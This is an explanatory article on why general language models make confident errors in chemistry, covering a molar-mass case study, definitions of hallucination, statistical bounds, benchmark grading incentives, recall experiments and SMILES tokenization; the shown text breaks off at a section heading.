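# Hallucination in specialised reasoning: why general language models make confident errors in chemistry and similar fields, and how detectors try to catch them

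## What does a confident error in chemical reasoning look like?

In AI research, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no support in the input or the world. Language models learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. General models, which learn mostly from broad text without special training in one field, can discuss chemistry easily and still misname a compound or invent part of a molecule. Chemistry is a good field for studying these errors because many chemical claims are about something definite, such as a formula or an arrangement of atoms, and researchers can check them with a database or a program.

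Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ChemAU*, a paper on sending doubtful reasoning steps to a small chemistry model, print a short case. The question is how many moles there are in 80 grams of "yellow prussiate of potash". A mole is the chemist's unit for counting particles, and the molar mass of a substance is the mass of one mole of it, so the answer is the mass divided by the molar mass. The model answers in three steps:

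1. It identifies yellow prussiate of potash as potassium ferricyanide, K₃[Fe(CN)₆].
2. It adds up the atomic masses and reaches a molar mass of 329.24 g/mol.
3. It divides 80 by 329.24 and gets 0.243 mol.

The total in step 2 is right for potassium ferricyanide, and so is the division. The mistake is in step 1. Yellow prussiate of potash is an old name for potassium ferrocyanide, K₄[Fe(CN)₆], which has a fourth potassium atom. The correct sum is

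4 × 39.098 + 55.845 + 6 × (12.011 + 14.007) ≈ 368.35 g/mol,

and 80 ÷ 368.35 gives about 0.217 mol. The model's figure is 12% too high.

Even the figure of 0.217 mol assumes that the salt is dry, whereas the commercial crystals hold three molecules of water for each unit of the salt. JECFA, the expert committee on food additives of the UN's food and health agencies, lists yellow prussiate of potash as K₄Fe(CN)₆·3H₂O, with a formula weight of 422.4. In that form, 80 grams contain 0.189 mol, and the question does not say which form it means. Official records do not always separate the two forms either. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority pointed out, in *Re‐evaluation of sodium ferrocyanide (E 535), potassium ferrocyanide (E 536)*, that EU rules describe the salt with its water but give it the dry form's registry number.

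If the answer sheet lists only 0.217, an examiner would mark a chemist wrong for assuming the commercial crystals. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. The study compared models' figures for band gaps (the energy an electron needs before a solid can conduct) with a database of computed values, which run 1–2 electronvolts below experiment. The comparison flagged 116 figures as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values.

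The general models in the *ChemAU* experiments were small and dated from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models still make this kind of error, but the rate varies widely by model and compound. Polat and colleagues measured "error given commitment", the share of a model's definite, gradable answers that were wrong. For molecular formulas, it ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 46% for Qwen3-235B. Pooled over four models, it was 0% for well-known compounds and 58% for recent ones, such as the drugs sotorasib and lenacapavir. The strongest models would probably answer the prussiate question correctly. The errors now mostly involve long-tail entities, the compounds and materials that appear rarely in training text.

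### Tokens and the reasoning chain

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are word pieces or groups of symbols. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3.

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability from 0 to 1, then adds one token to the text. The token probability is the probability the model gave that token. For the words "potassium ferricyanide", Liu and colleagues report a value of 0.72 in the first step, rising to 1.0 by the third. They call these values logits, a term that usually means the raw scores used to compute the probabilities, but their formula treats them as probabilities. A token probability measures how well a token fits the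 text before it, so it tracks truth only to the extent that true continuations are also the likely ones.

The three steps form a reasoning chain, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each step uses the result of the one before, so the error in the formula carries into the molar mass and then the answer.

### Four ways to write a compound

The first step in the prussiate answer is translating a common name into a formula. Chemists have at least four ways to write the same compound. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) illustrates three of them with aspirin, and the table adds a fourth, the formula.

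| Form | Aspirin | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | aspirin | Nothing about the structure |
| Molecular formula | C₉H₈O₄ | How many atoms of each element |
| IUPAC name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | The structure, through the international naming rules |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | The atoms and bonds, as a line of characters |

In SMILES, ethanol is written `CCO`, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. The hydrogen atoms are left out because the reader can work them out. In the string for aspirin, the equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and a lower-case c is a carbon atom in an aromatic ring such as benzene. The two 1s mark the atoms that join to close that ring. The last part, `C(=O)O`, is a carboxylic acid, which is an example of a functional group, a small set of bonded atoms that gives a molecule characteristic behaviour.

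Molecular formulas, SMILES strings and IUPAC names do not correspond one to one. The formula C₂H₆O fits both ethanol and dimethyl ether, and the SMILES strings `CCO` and `OCC` both represent ethanol. A molecule can also have several valid IUPAC names, so *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes accepting any name that a parsing program can turn back into the intended structure.

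Still, a careful reader could use rules to convert between a SMILES string and an IUPAC name, but would have to know already that "yellow prussiate of potash" is K₄[Fe(CN)₆], because no rule connects the two. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on single steps of this kind. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% for converting common names into IUPAC names, and from 29.4% to 56.6% for converting them into SMILES. On questions about a compound's properties, the models that reason before answering scored about 90%. The prussiate answer fits this pattern, because the model mistranslated the name and then worked competently on the wrong compound.

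A reader who doesn't know chemistry is unlikely to catch the error. Both salts exist, and their names differ by one letter and their formulas by one subscript. The molar mass the model gives for potassium ferricyanide, 329.24 g/mol, is correct, and a calculator will confirm the division. Searching for the old name would expose the error, but a layperson has no particular reason to do so, since the model presents the translation as a plain definition. A chemist can use the colour, because ferrocyanide forms yellow crystals and ferricyanide forms deep red ones. Such similar names are common in chemistry. *MolErr2Fix* (2025), a benchmark of errors in descriptions of molecules, gives the example of sulfonate and sulfonamide.

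### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for several different things. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. With general models it came to mean any plausible falsehood. Liu and colleagues propose judging each claim against a stated reference "world", which may be a document, a database or a simulator. For the prussiate question, that world would have to specify whether the salt is dry or hydrated.

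Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong answers that express no doubt. Under their definition, "I am not sure, but maybe potassium ferricyanide" expresses uncertainty and is not a hallucination. Only 35% of the hallucination papers in their audit of five major conferences define the word this way. They single out confident errors because these lack the hedging that would prompt a reader to check.

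Either definition covers an arithmetic slip if the model states the result without hedging. Such a slip is still worth distinguishing from an invented fact because it is much easier to find. The model starts from correct inputs but miscalculates, as when it divides 80 by 368.35 and writes 0.271, and the reader can find the error with just a calculator. In a misreading, the model answers a different question from the one asked. If the user wants the moles of potassium ions in 80 grams of the salt and the model gives the moles of the salt, every sentence in the answer may be true. When each claim is judged separately, such an answer contains no hallucination unless the model also makes a false claim about its input, such as "the question asks for moles of the salt". The answer as a whole is still confidently wrong, which makes it a hallucination in the sense that Kim and colleagues prefer.

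An outdated fact is harder to classify. A model that gives an atomic weight from before its latest revision is repeating a real source. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality and judges some errors against the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the same split, with factuality judged against an outside reference and hallucination against the evidence the model should have used. By these definitions, the old atomic weight is a factual error but not a hallucination.

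Researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the input or the model's own text. For example, a model might write K₄[Fe(CN)₆] in one step and count three potassium atoms in the next, a mistake that a reader can spot without a reference book. An extrinsic error is not supported by anything outside the model's text. The name in the prussiate answer is an extrinsic error, because a reader who does not already know the compound could not rule out ferricyanide from the question alone.

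Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, apply the distinction to whole reasoning chains. Their intrinsic errors include self-contradictions in the reasoning and SMILES strings that describe no possible molecule. Their main extrinsic error is the fabricated claim, in which the reasoning mentions a functional group that is absent from the input, the model's answer and the reference structure. In one example, a model called Chem-R mentions nitrogen atoms in its reasoning but then returns exactly the right molecule, which contains no nitrogen.

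### Three sources of error

A wrong chemical statement can arise in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The model may never have learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary when no pattern in the data explains it. Their example is a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Old trade names are largely arbitrary in this sense. If the training text never linked "yellow prussiate of potash" to ferrocyanide, a model can do little better than guess.

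A model may have learned a rule but apply it badly. Reading a SMILES string and calculating a molar mass both follow rules, as does much reasoning about reactions. *From Answers to States* (2026) checks such reasoning step by step. In a task that involved ranking reaction conditions, 99.4% of the models' answers passed a basic validity check, but only 11.6% agreed with the benchmark's record of the chemistry. The paper attributes many of the failures to poorly matching general chemical knowledge to the particular atoms and conditions of the problem, and fewer to a complete lack of knowledge.

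A model may also have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage that originally preceded each one, but could not recall 25–33% when the questions took other forms and they had to answer without reasoning first. Saadi and Wang found a starker gap in chemistry. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry-specialised model, could name 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. It gave the right medical use for 40.3% of them when the question contained the drug's name, but for only 3.2% when it contained the SMILES string.

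These failures can look identical on the page. To tell missing knowledge from inaccurate use of it, Kim and colleagues propose asking the same question in about ten different wordings, without adding hints. If any wording produces the correct answer, the model had access to the knowledge. If none does, the fact is probably missing or out of reach, although another wording might still work. The prussiate answer comes from a single run, so we can't tell whether the model had never learned the old name or had failed to recall it.

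### Calibration, recall and precision

Anyone who wants to catch such errors automatically needs a way to measure how well their method works. In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims about compounds, 80 true and 20 false, and attaches a confidence to each.

| Model's confidence | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This model is perfectly calibrated because 90% of its 0.9 claims and 70% of its 0.7 claims are true. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

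Suppose a detector flags every claim with a confidence below 0.8, and 15 of the 50 claims it flags are false. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Flagging all 100 claims would raise recall to 100% and cut precision to 20%.

The detector misses five false claims. They have the same confidence as the 45 true claims in their row, so no confidence threshold can separate them, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. If the model is badly calibrated, the detector can miss more errors. For example, if the model had given all 100 claims a confidence of 0.95, the detector would have flagged none of them and missed all 20 errors.

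## Why does a missing fact produce an answer instead of "I don't know"?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions usefully and make fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that both stages push a model towards guessing. A base model guesses because it imitates text in which people mostly state facts. Post-training doesn't fully remove the habit, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) refined the argument and tested part of it on four leading models.

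### Why a base model guesses

The argument about pretraining is a mathematical proof that if a calibrated model would be bad at judging whether statements are valid, it must also make errors when it writes them.

A finite set of plausible texts, such as one-line statements about compounds, can be divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. "I don't know" counts as valid. The base model gives each text a probability, and err is the total probability it gives to errors, or the share of its output that is wrong.

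Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The language model itself serves as the judge, through a simple rule. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The share of texts that this rule misjudges is err_iiv. If the training data contain no errors, then for any language model

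err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training data those texts make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the rule can fail, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. An accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in err as in err_iiv. For the second kind of failure, suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the training data, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. At most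 |V| of those texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be on errors.

For facts that the training data never mention, the rule can do little better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and the bound on err is close to 1.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by the same factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would improve the model's predictions, and training normally makes such simple improvements.

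A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly, and its δ would be large. To predict well, a base model has to write "I don't know" about as often as people do in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and they note that writers seldom break off a sentence to admit they have no idea. A handbook that mentions yellow prussiate of potash goes on to identify it. A base model will probably continue the same way, whether or not it has learned what the compound is.

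### A thousand trade names

For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on the hallucination rate simplifies to roughly the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If the training text mentions trade names of compounds 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of names that appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%. A calibrated base model should then misidentify the compound at least about 20% of the time.

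The model won't necessarily make its errors on those 200 names, because it may have memorised them. Their number helps estimate how often names missing from the text will come up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the mentions so far were of names that appeared only once, about a fifth of future mentions will be of names that have not appeared yet, and the model can only guess at those.

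The calculation divides by the total number of mentions, not the number of different names. If the text instead contains 1,000 different names, with 200 appearing once and 800 appearing ten times each, there are 8,200 mentions and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The lower figure assumes that people ask about each name as often as the text mentions it, so a chemist who mostly looks up obscure names would see more errors.

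The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question c. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20%, 999 possible wrong compounds for each name and perfect calibration (δ = 0).

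| Training examples (N) | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 8% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18% |

With only 1,000 mentions, the correction is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate and the 20% in the example is a rule of thumb. With 100 million mentions, the guaranteed minimum is close to 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so no general argument of this kind could prove a much higher minimum.

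The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that test questions have the same distribution as the training examples. Real data are messier, which would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that every answer is random and unrelated to the others, which fits birthdays better than trade names. "Prussiate" is an old word for certain cyanide compounds of iron. Red prussiate of potash is potassium ferricyanide, which the model in the *ChemAU* example wrongly gave as the yellow compound. A model that had learned only what "prussiate" means would have two candidates to choose from. With only one wrong answer available, the correction 2/min|E_c| equals 2 and the bound is useless, although the model would still be guessing.

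Many chemical facts, such as molar masses and IUPAC names, are not arbitrary in this sense and would count as "systematic" because they follow from rules. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts or on facts that appear many times in training.

Kalai and colleagues raise the sharpest problem for their own singleton account. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as personal web pages, indexes and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that something else causes many errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

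### Are such errors inevitable?

The bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training often reduces calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for the chatbots people use. It does imply that a model can avoid errors on arbitrary facts only by giving up calibration in the sense of δ, and Kalai and colleagues think a well-behaved chatbot should do that. Their example is a program that never hallucinates because it uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed list of questions, including the chemical symbol for gold, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

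Others maintain that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs. One lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "truth" so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. Another uses problems that no computer program can solve in every case, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop running.

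These proofs show that errors exist, but not how common they are. The first constructs its "truth" so that the models get it wrong, unlike a real chemical fact such as the formula of potassium ferrocyanide. The second considers a model that must answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign that the model is incomplete, while Kalai and colleagues base their argument on the model being able to refuse, so the two groups are partly arguing about different things. The most relevant point for chemistry is that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This explains why some facts will be missing, but not why the model answers anyway.

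### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the failure to do this on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a trade name, it scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

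| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | Guess |
| −1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | "I don't know" |
| −3 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | "I don't know" |

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know". If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises the expected score even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. At 30% confidence, "I don't know" is the better choice for any penalty above about 0.43.

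Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. One of the nine is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes chemistry. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its scoring guide may still rank that response below a fair answer that contains some hallucination.

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues measured how caution affects scores under this kind of grading. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, a trivia test. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. The table shows each result without and with the safeguard. The shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions are calculated from the published scores and could be off by about a point.

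| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points and its right answers by 7 points. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but GPT-5 would drop on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

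Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They would add these rubrics to the main tests instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. Some human exams already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. In one test, the researchers told the models that declining to answer would earn half credit, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. On a scale with that penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the safeguard. The models can therefore adjust somewhat to a stated rule, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

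The study also reports that the safeguard improved scores under an open rubric with no penalty, but the researchers changed the safeguard for this case. When its two attempts disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of declining to answer. The gain shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it doesn't show whether declining to answer still lowers accuracy.

It is unclear how much hallucination the grading causes. Guessing provably maximises the score, but neither study compared otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules. The table also gives a reason to doubt how much the grading matters. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers compete on much the same leaderboards, so developers evidently have room to choose how cautious a model should be.

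Some grading now penalises wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. That threshold may still be too low for a question about a drug and too high for a brainstorming session. Proponents of open rubrics acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to limit its guessing only when the instructions mention a penalty.

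### Do rare compounds fit the pattern?

If missing facts cause the errors, the errors should be concentrated among compounds that rarely appear in training text. The molecular formulas that Polat and colleagues collected fit this well. Their error rates of 58% for recent compounds and 0% for well-known ones come from four groups ordered by rarity. Of the 98 wrong formulas, 69 were in the rarest group, 27 in the next, and only two in the remaining groups.

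Of the formulas that models committed to, 22% were wrong. Error rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 46% for Qwen3-235B, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 10% and DeepSeek v4 Pro at 20%. The singleton rate alone can't explain this spread, because the compounds were the same for every model. The models may have trained on different text, stored it with different success or learned to decline to answer to different degrees, and the data can't easily separate these explanations. In particular, the number of missing answers is a poor guide to how often a model declined, because the program that extracted the formulas couldn't read ones with typographic subscripts and recorded them as no answer.

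The measure of rarity is also indirect, because Polat and colleagues ordered the compounds by their identification numbers in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. Newer entries tend to have higher numbers, so the ordering reflects recency as well as rarity. Sotorasib, one of the drugs in the rarest group, received US approval in 2021 and has since appeared in many papers and news reports. A model might get sotorasib's formula wrong because its training text predates most of that coverage, or because it learned little from the coverage it was trained on. Later models will probably do better on these drugs and make similar errors on newer ones.

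Accuracy also fell with obscurity in a smaller set of questions on the half-lives of 63 isotopes, which didn't rely on PubChem numbers. The models gave the right half-life 98% of the time for famous isotopes, 95% for common ones, 88% for rare ones and 44% for superheavy and exotic ones. These figures count a missing answer as wrong. GPT-5.5, which made almost no errors on formulas, got only 82% right across all the isotopes. A low error rate on one kind of chemical fact may therefore mean only that the test didn't include the obscure facts that the model lacks.

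Some of the errors, however, don't look like missing facts. Polat and colleagues give examples of a wrong formula for ampicillin, an antibiotic prescribed since the 1960s, and a wrong formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) for halite, the mineral form of table salt. Training text must mention both substances many times. A proper test of the singleton account would compare how often each formula appears in a model's training text with the model's errors before and after post-training, but the formula data don't include those counts. Kalai and colleagues do say that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

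### Is the fact missing, or does the model fail to select it?

A model that gives the wrong formula for ampicillin may still have the correct one stored. Calderon and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia facts had already suggested this, because strong models could complete a passage but not answer a question about it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for these missing answers inside the models.

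A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a state. From the final state it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next one. Ruscio and Thompson apply two tests to the first token of the correct answer:

- **Read:** can a decoder find the token in the states of the middle layers, ahead of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type?
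- **Write:** does the token have the highest logit at the end, among tokens that contain a letter or digit?

The selection margin is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of its strongest rival. For example, if the correct token had a logit of 12.1 and its strongest rival had 12.9, the margin would be −0.8 and the model would write the rival. The correct answer may have been readable a few layers earlier.

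Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models 500 trivia questions each, on topics such as birthplaces and authors, and examined the failures with three decoders. The decoders could read the correct token in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and decoder. A control decoder trained on scrambled answers still flagged 10% to 15%, so a good part of the raw figure could be noise. All three decoders agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. This suggests that models sometimes represent the correct answer when they give a wrong one, but most failures show no clear trace of it. A better decoder might find more, so a missing trace doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

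In a further experiment, the researchers edited the final state to give the correct token as much support as correct answers usually have. The correct token then came first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. This shows that the models write a token when it has enough support, but leaves open whether they had learned the fact. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, and the edit also worked on unreadable failures. Among failures with similar starting margins, the readable ones were somewhat harder to fix.

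Changing the prompt's format gives better evidence. A model answered some questions correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying an internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a successful run on a different question restored it in at most 12%. The model must have stored the fact in these cases, but they were fairly uncommon, with only 18 to 45 usable pairs per model.

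A bias towards common words is at most a small part of the explanation. In 67% to 82% of failures, the average final state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and tokens favoured in this way tended to be frequent in ordinary text. But removing the part of the state most closely linked to word frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of failures.

The results may not carry over to chemistry or to larger models. All the questions were general trivia, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Qwen3-235B, the weakest model on Polat and colleagues' formulas, has 235 billion. The focus on the first token is a more serious limitation. After the edit, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct, because the model often made a mistake after the first token. In chemistry, the first token may not distinguish the right answer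 from the wrong one. "Potassium ferrocyanide" and "potassium ferricyanide" begin with the same word, and both formulas begin with K, so a model that wrote the wrong salt could still pass the write test.

Polat and colleagues had each model answer the same chemistry question eight times. For formation energies, the right value was often among the eight answers, and choosing from them cut the error rate from 31% to 21%. The models had apparently learned many of these values but produced them unreliably. For rare formulas, the answers scattered. The most common one made up only about a fifth of the samples on average, and the correct formula was not among them. This suggests that the models never learned these formulas. But a formula can also be worked out by counting the atoms in a structure, so a model that had learned the structure of lenacapavir but miscounted its atoms would also produce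 scattered wrong formulas.

Asking again can recover a fact the model stored but failed to select, but a formula it never learned has to come from an outside source or further training.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first and then raise it. One possible explanation is that, along with the new facts, the model learns to state things that its earlier training gave it no basis for. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a model on the formulas of recent drugs could end up with one that gets those drugs right but guesses more readily about compounds it was not fine-tuned on.

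## Why does chemical notation cause errors even when the facts are known?

To work out a compound's formula by counting atoms, a model has to read the structure correctly from a line of text. A model can correctly state what a compound is used for and add up atomic masses, but still omit an atom or insert an extra one when reading or writing the notation.

### How SMILES describes a molecule

A molecule is a network, or graph, of atoms joined by bonds. SMILES turns the graph into a line of text by following a path through it and writing down each atom on the way. One valid string for caffeine is

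`CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C)C(=O)N2C`

The symbols mean the same as in the string for aspirin, and a reader can recover the molecule in four steps:

1. Each letter stands for an atom, which gives eight carbons, four nitrogens and two oxygens. Letters side by side share a single bond.
2. In `C(=O)N`, the carbon has a double bond to the oxygen in the side branch and a single bond to the nitrogen. The oxygen and nitrogen are neighbours in the string, but no bond joins them.
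3. The two atoms followed by 1 share a bond that closes a ring, and so do the two atoms followed by 2. The digits are only labels.
4. Hydrogen atoms fill the bonds left over. Carbon normally forms four bonds, nitrogen three and oxygen two. Three of the carbons have only one visible bond, so each carries three hydrogens. The carbon in `N1C=N` has three and carries one hydrogen. No other atom has a bond to spare, so caffeine has ten hydrogens and the formula C₈H₁₀N₄O₂.

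Ring closures are the easiest part to get wrong. The carbon and nitrogen labelled 2 are direct neighbours in the molecule but stand 19 characters apart in the string. If a reader misses the bond between them, each atom appears to have a free bond and gets an extra hydrogen. The formula becomes C₈H₁₂N₄O₂, with a molar mass of 196.2 g/mol instead of 194.2. As with yellow prussiate of potash, the answer would be wrong even if every later calculation were correct.

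Square brackets enclose atoms that the default rules don't cover, such as `[O-]`, an oxygen with a negative charge. *ChemFixer*, a 2025 system for correcting invalid molecules, gives the example of `[nH]`, an aromatic nitrogen with a hydrogen attached.

The path can start at any atom, so most molecules have many valid strings. Another one for caffeine is

`Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O`

The lower-case letters appear because chemistry software commonly treats caffeine's two rings as aromatic. In this string, the two atoms labelled 1 are 21 characters apart, but in the first string the same atoms are only four characters apart, so a bond that is easy to see in one string may be hard to see in another. Programs such as RDKit, a widely used open-source chemistry toolkit, use fixed rules to choose one standard string for each molecule, called its canonical SMILES.

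### How tokens cut across chemical units

Before a language model reads these strings, a program called a tokenizer splits them into tokens. Many general models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often occur together in a large sample of text. Most of that text is prose and computer code, so the merges have little to do with chemistry. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023), an early benchmark, listed this as a reason models have trouble with SMILES, along with the unwritten hydrogens and the many valid strings for one molecule.

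*The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the tokenizer of Llama 3, a general model from Meta. Toluene, `Cc1ccccc1`, is a benzene ring with one extra carbon attached. The tokenizer splits it into `Cc`, `1`, `cc`, `ccc` and `1`. The first token joins the attached carbon to one of the ring's carbons, and the other five ring carbons are split into groups of two and three. To count the ring's atoms, the model must have learned how many atoms each token contains and which of them belong to the ring. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a system for modifying molecules, notes that the same fragment may also break into different tokens depending on the text around it.

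Kalamkar and colleagues tested how much this matters. They further trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 twice on the same mixture of chemistry and general text, once with its ordinary vocabulary and once with about 17,800 added tokens, most of them common pieces of SMILES strings. The table shows how many answers exactly matched the reference.

| Task | Questions | Ordinary vocabulary | Added chemical tokens |
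|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 4,062 | 201 | 2,507 |
| Predict the starting materials | 4,156 | 22 | 1,366 |
| IUPAC name to SMILES | 2,993 | 139 | 1,695 |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 2,993 | 7 | 171 |
| SMILES to molecular formula | 2,993 | 357 | 77 |

The added tokens raised the share of correct reaction products from 5% to 62%, but they made the model worse at deriving formulas from SMILES, probably because the new vocabulary represents the whole toluene molecule as a single token. That makes toluene easy to recognise, but the model can count its atoms only if it has learned what the token contains.

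*FORGE* took the opposite approach and gave a Qwen3 model separate tokens for individual atoms, bonds and ring digits. This improved results on all 13 of its held-out ranking tests. Larger and smaller tokens have therefore each helped on different tasks. *AtomDisc* (2025) also reports large drops in accuracy on three reaction tasks after removing its special atom tokens. But those tokens give the model extra information about the structure, so the result is weaker evidence about how a tokenizer should split the string.

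### How well do models handle structures?

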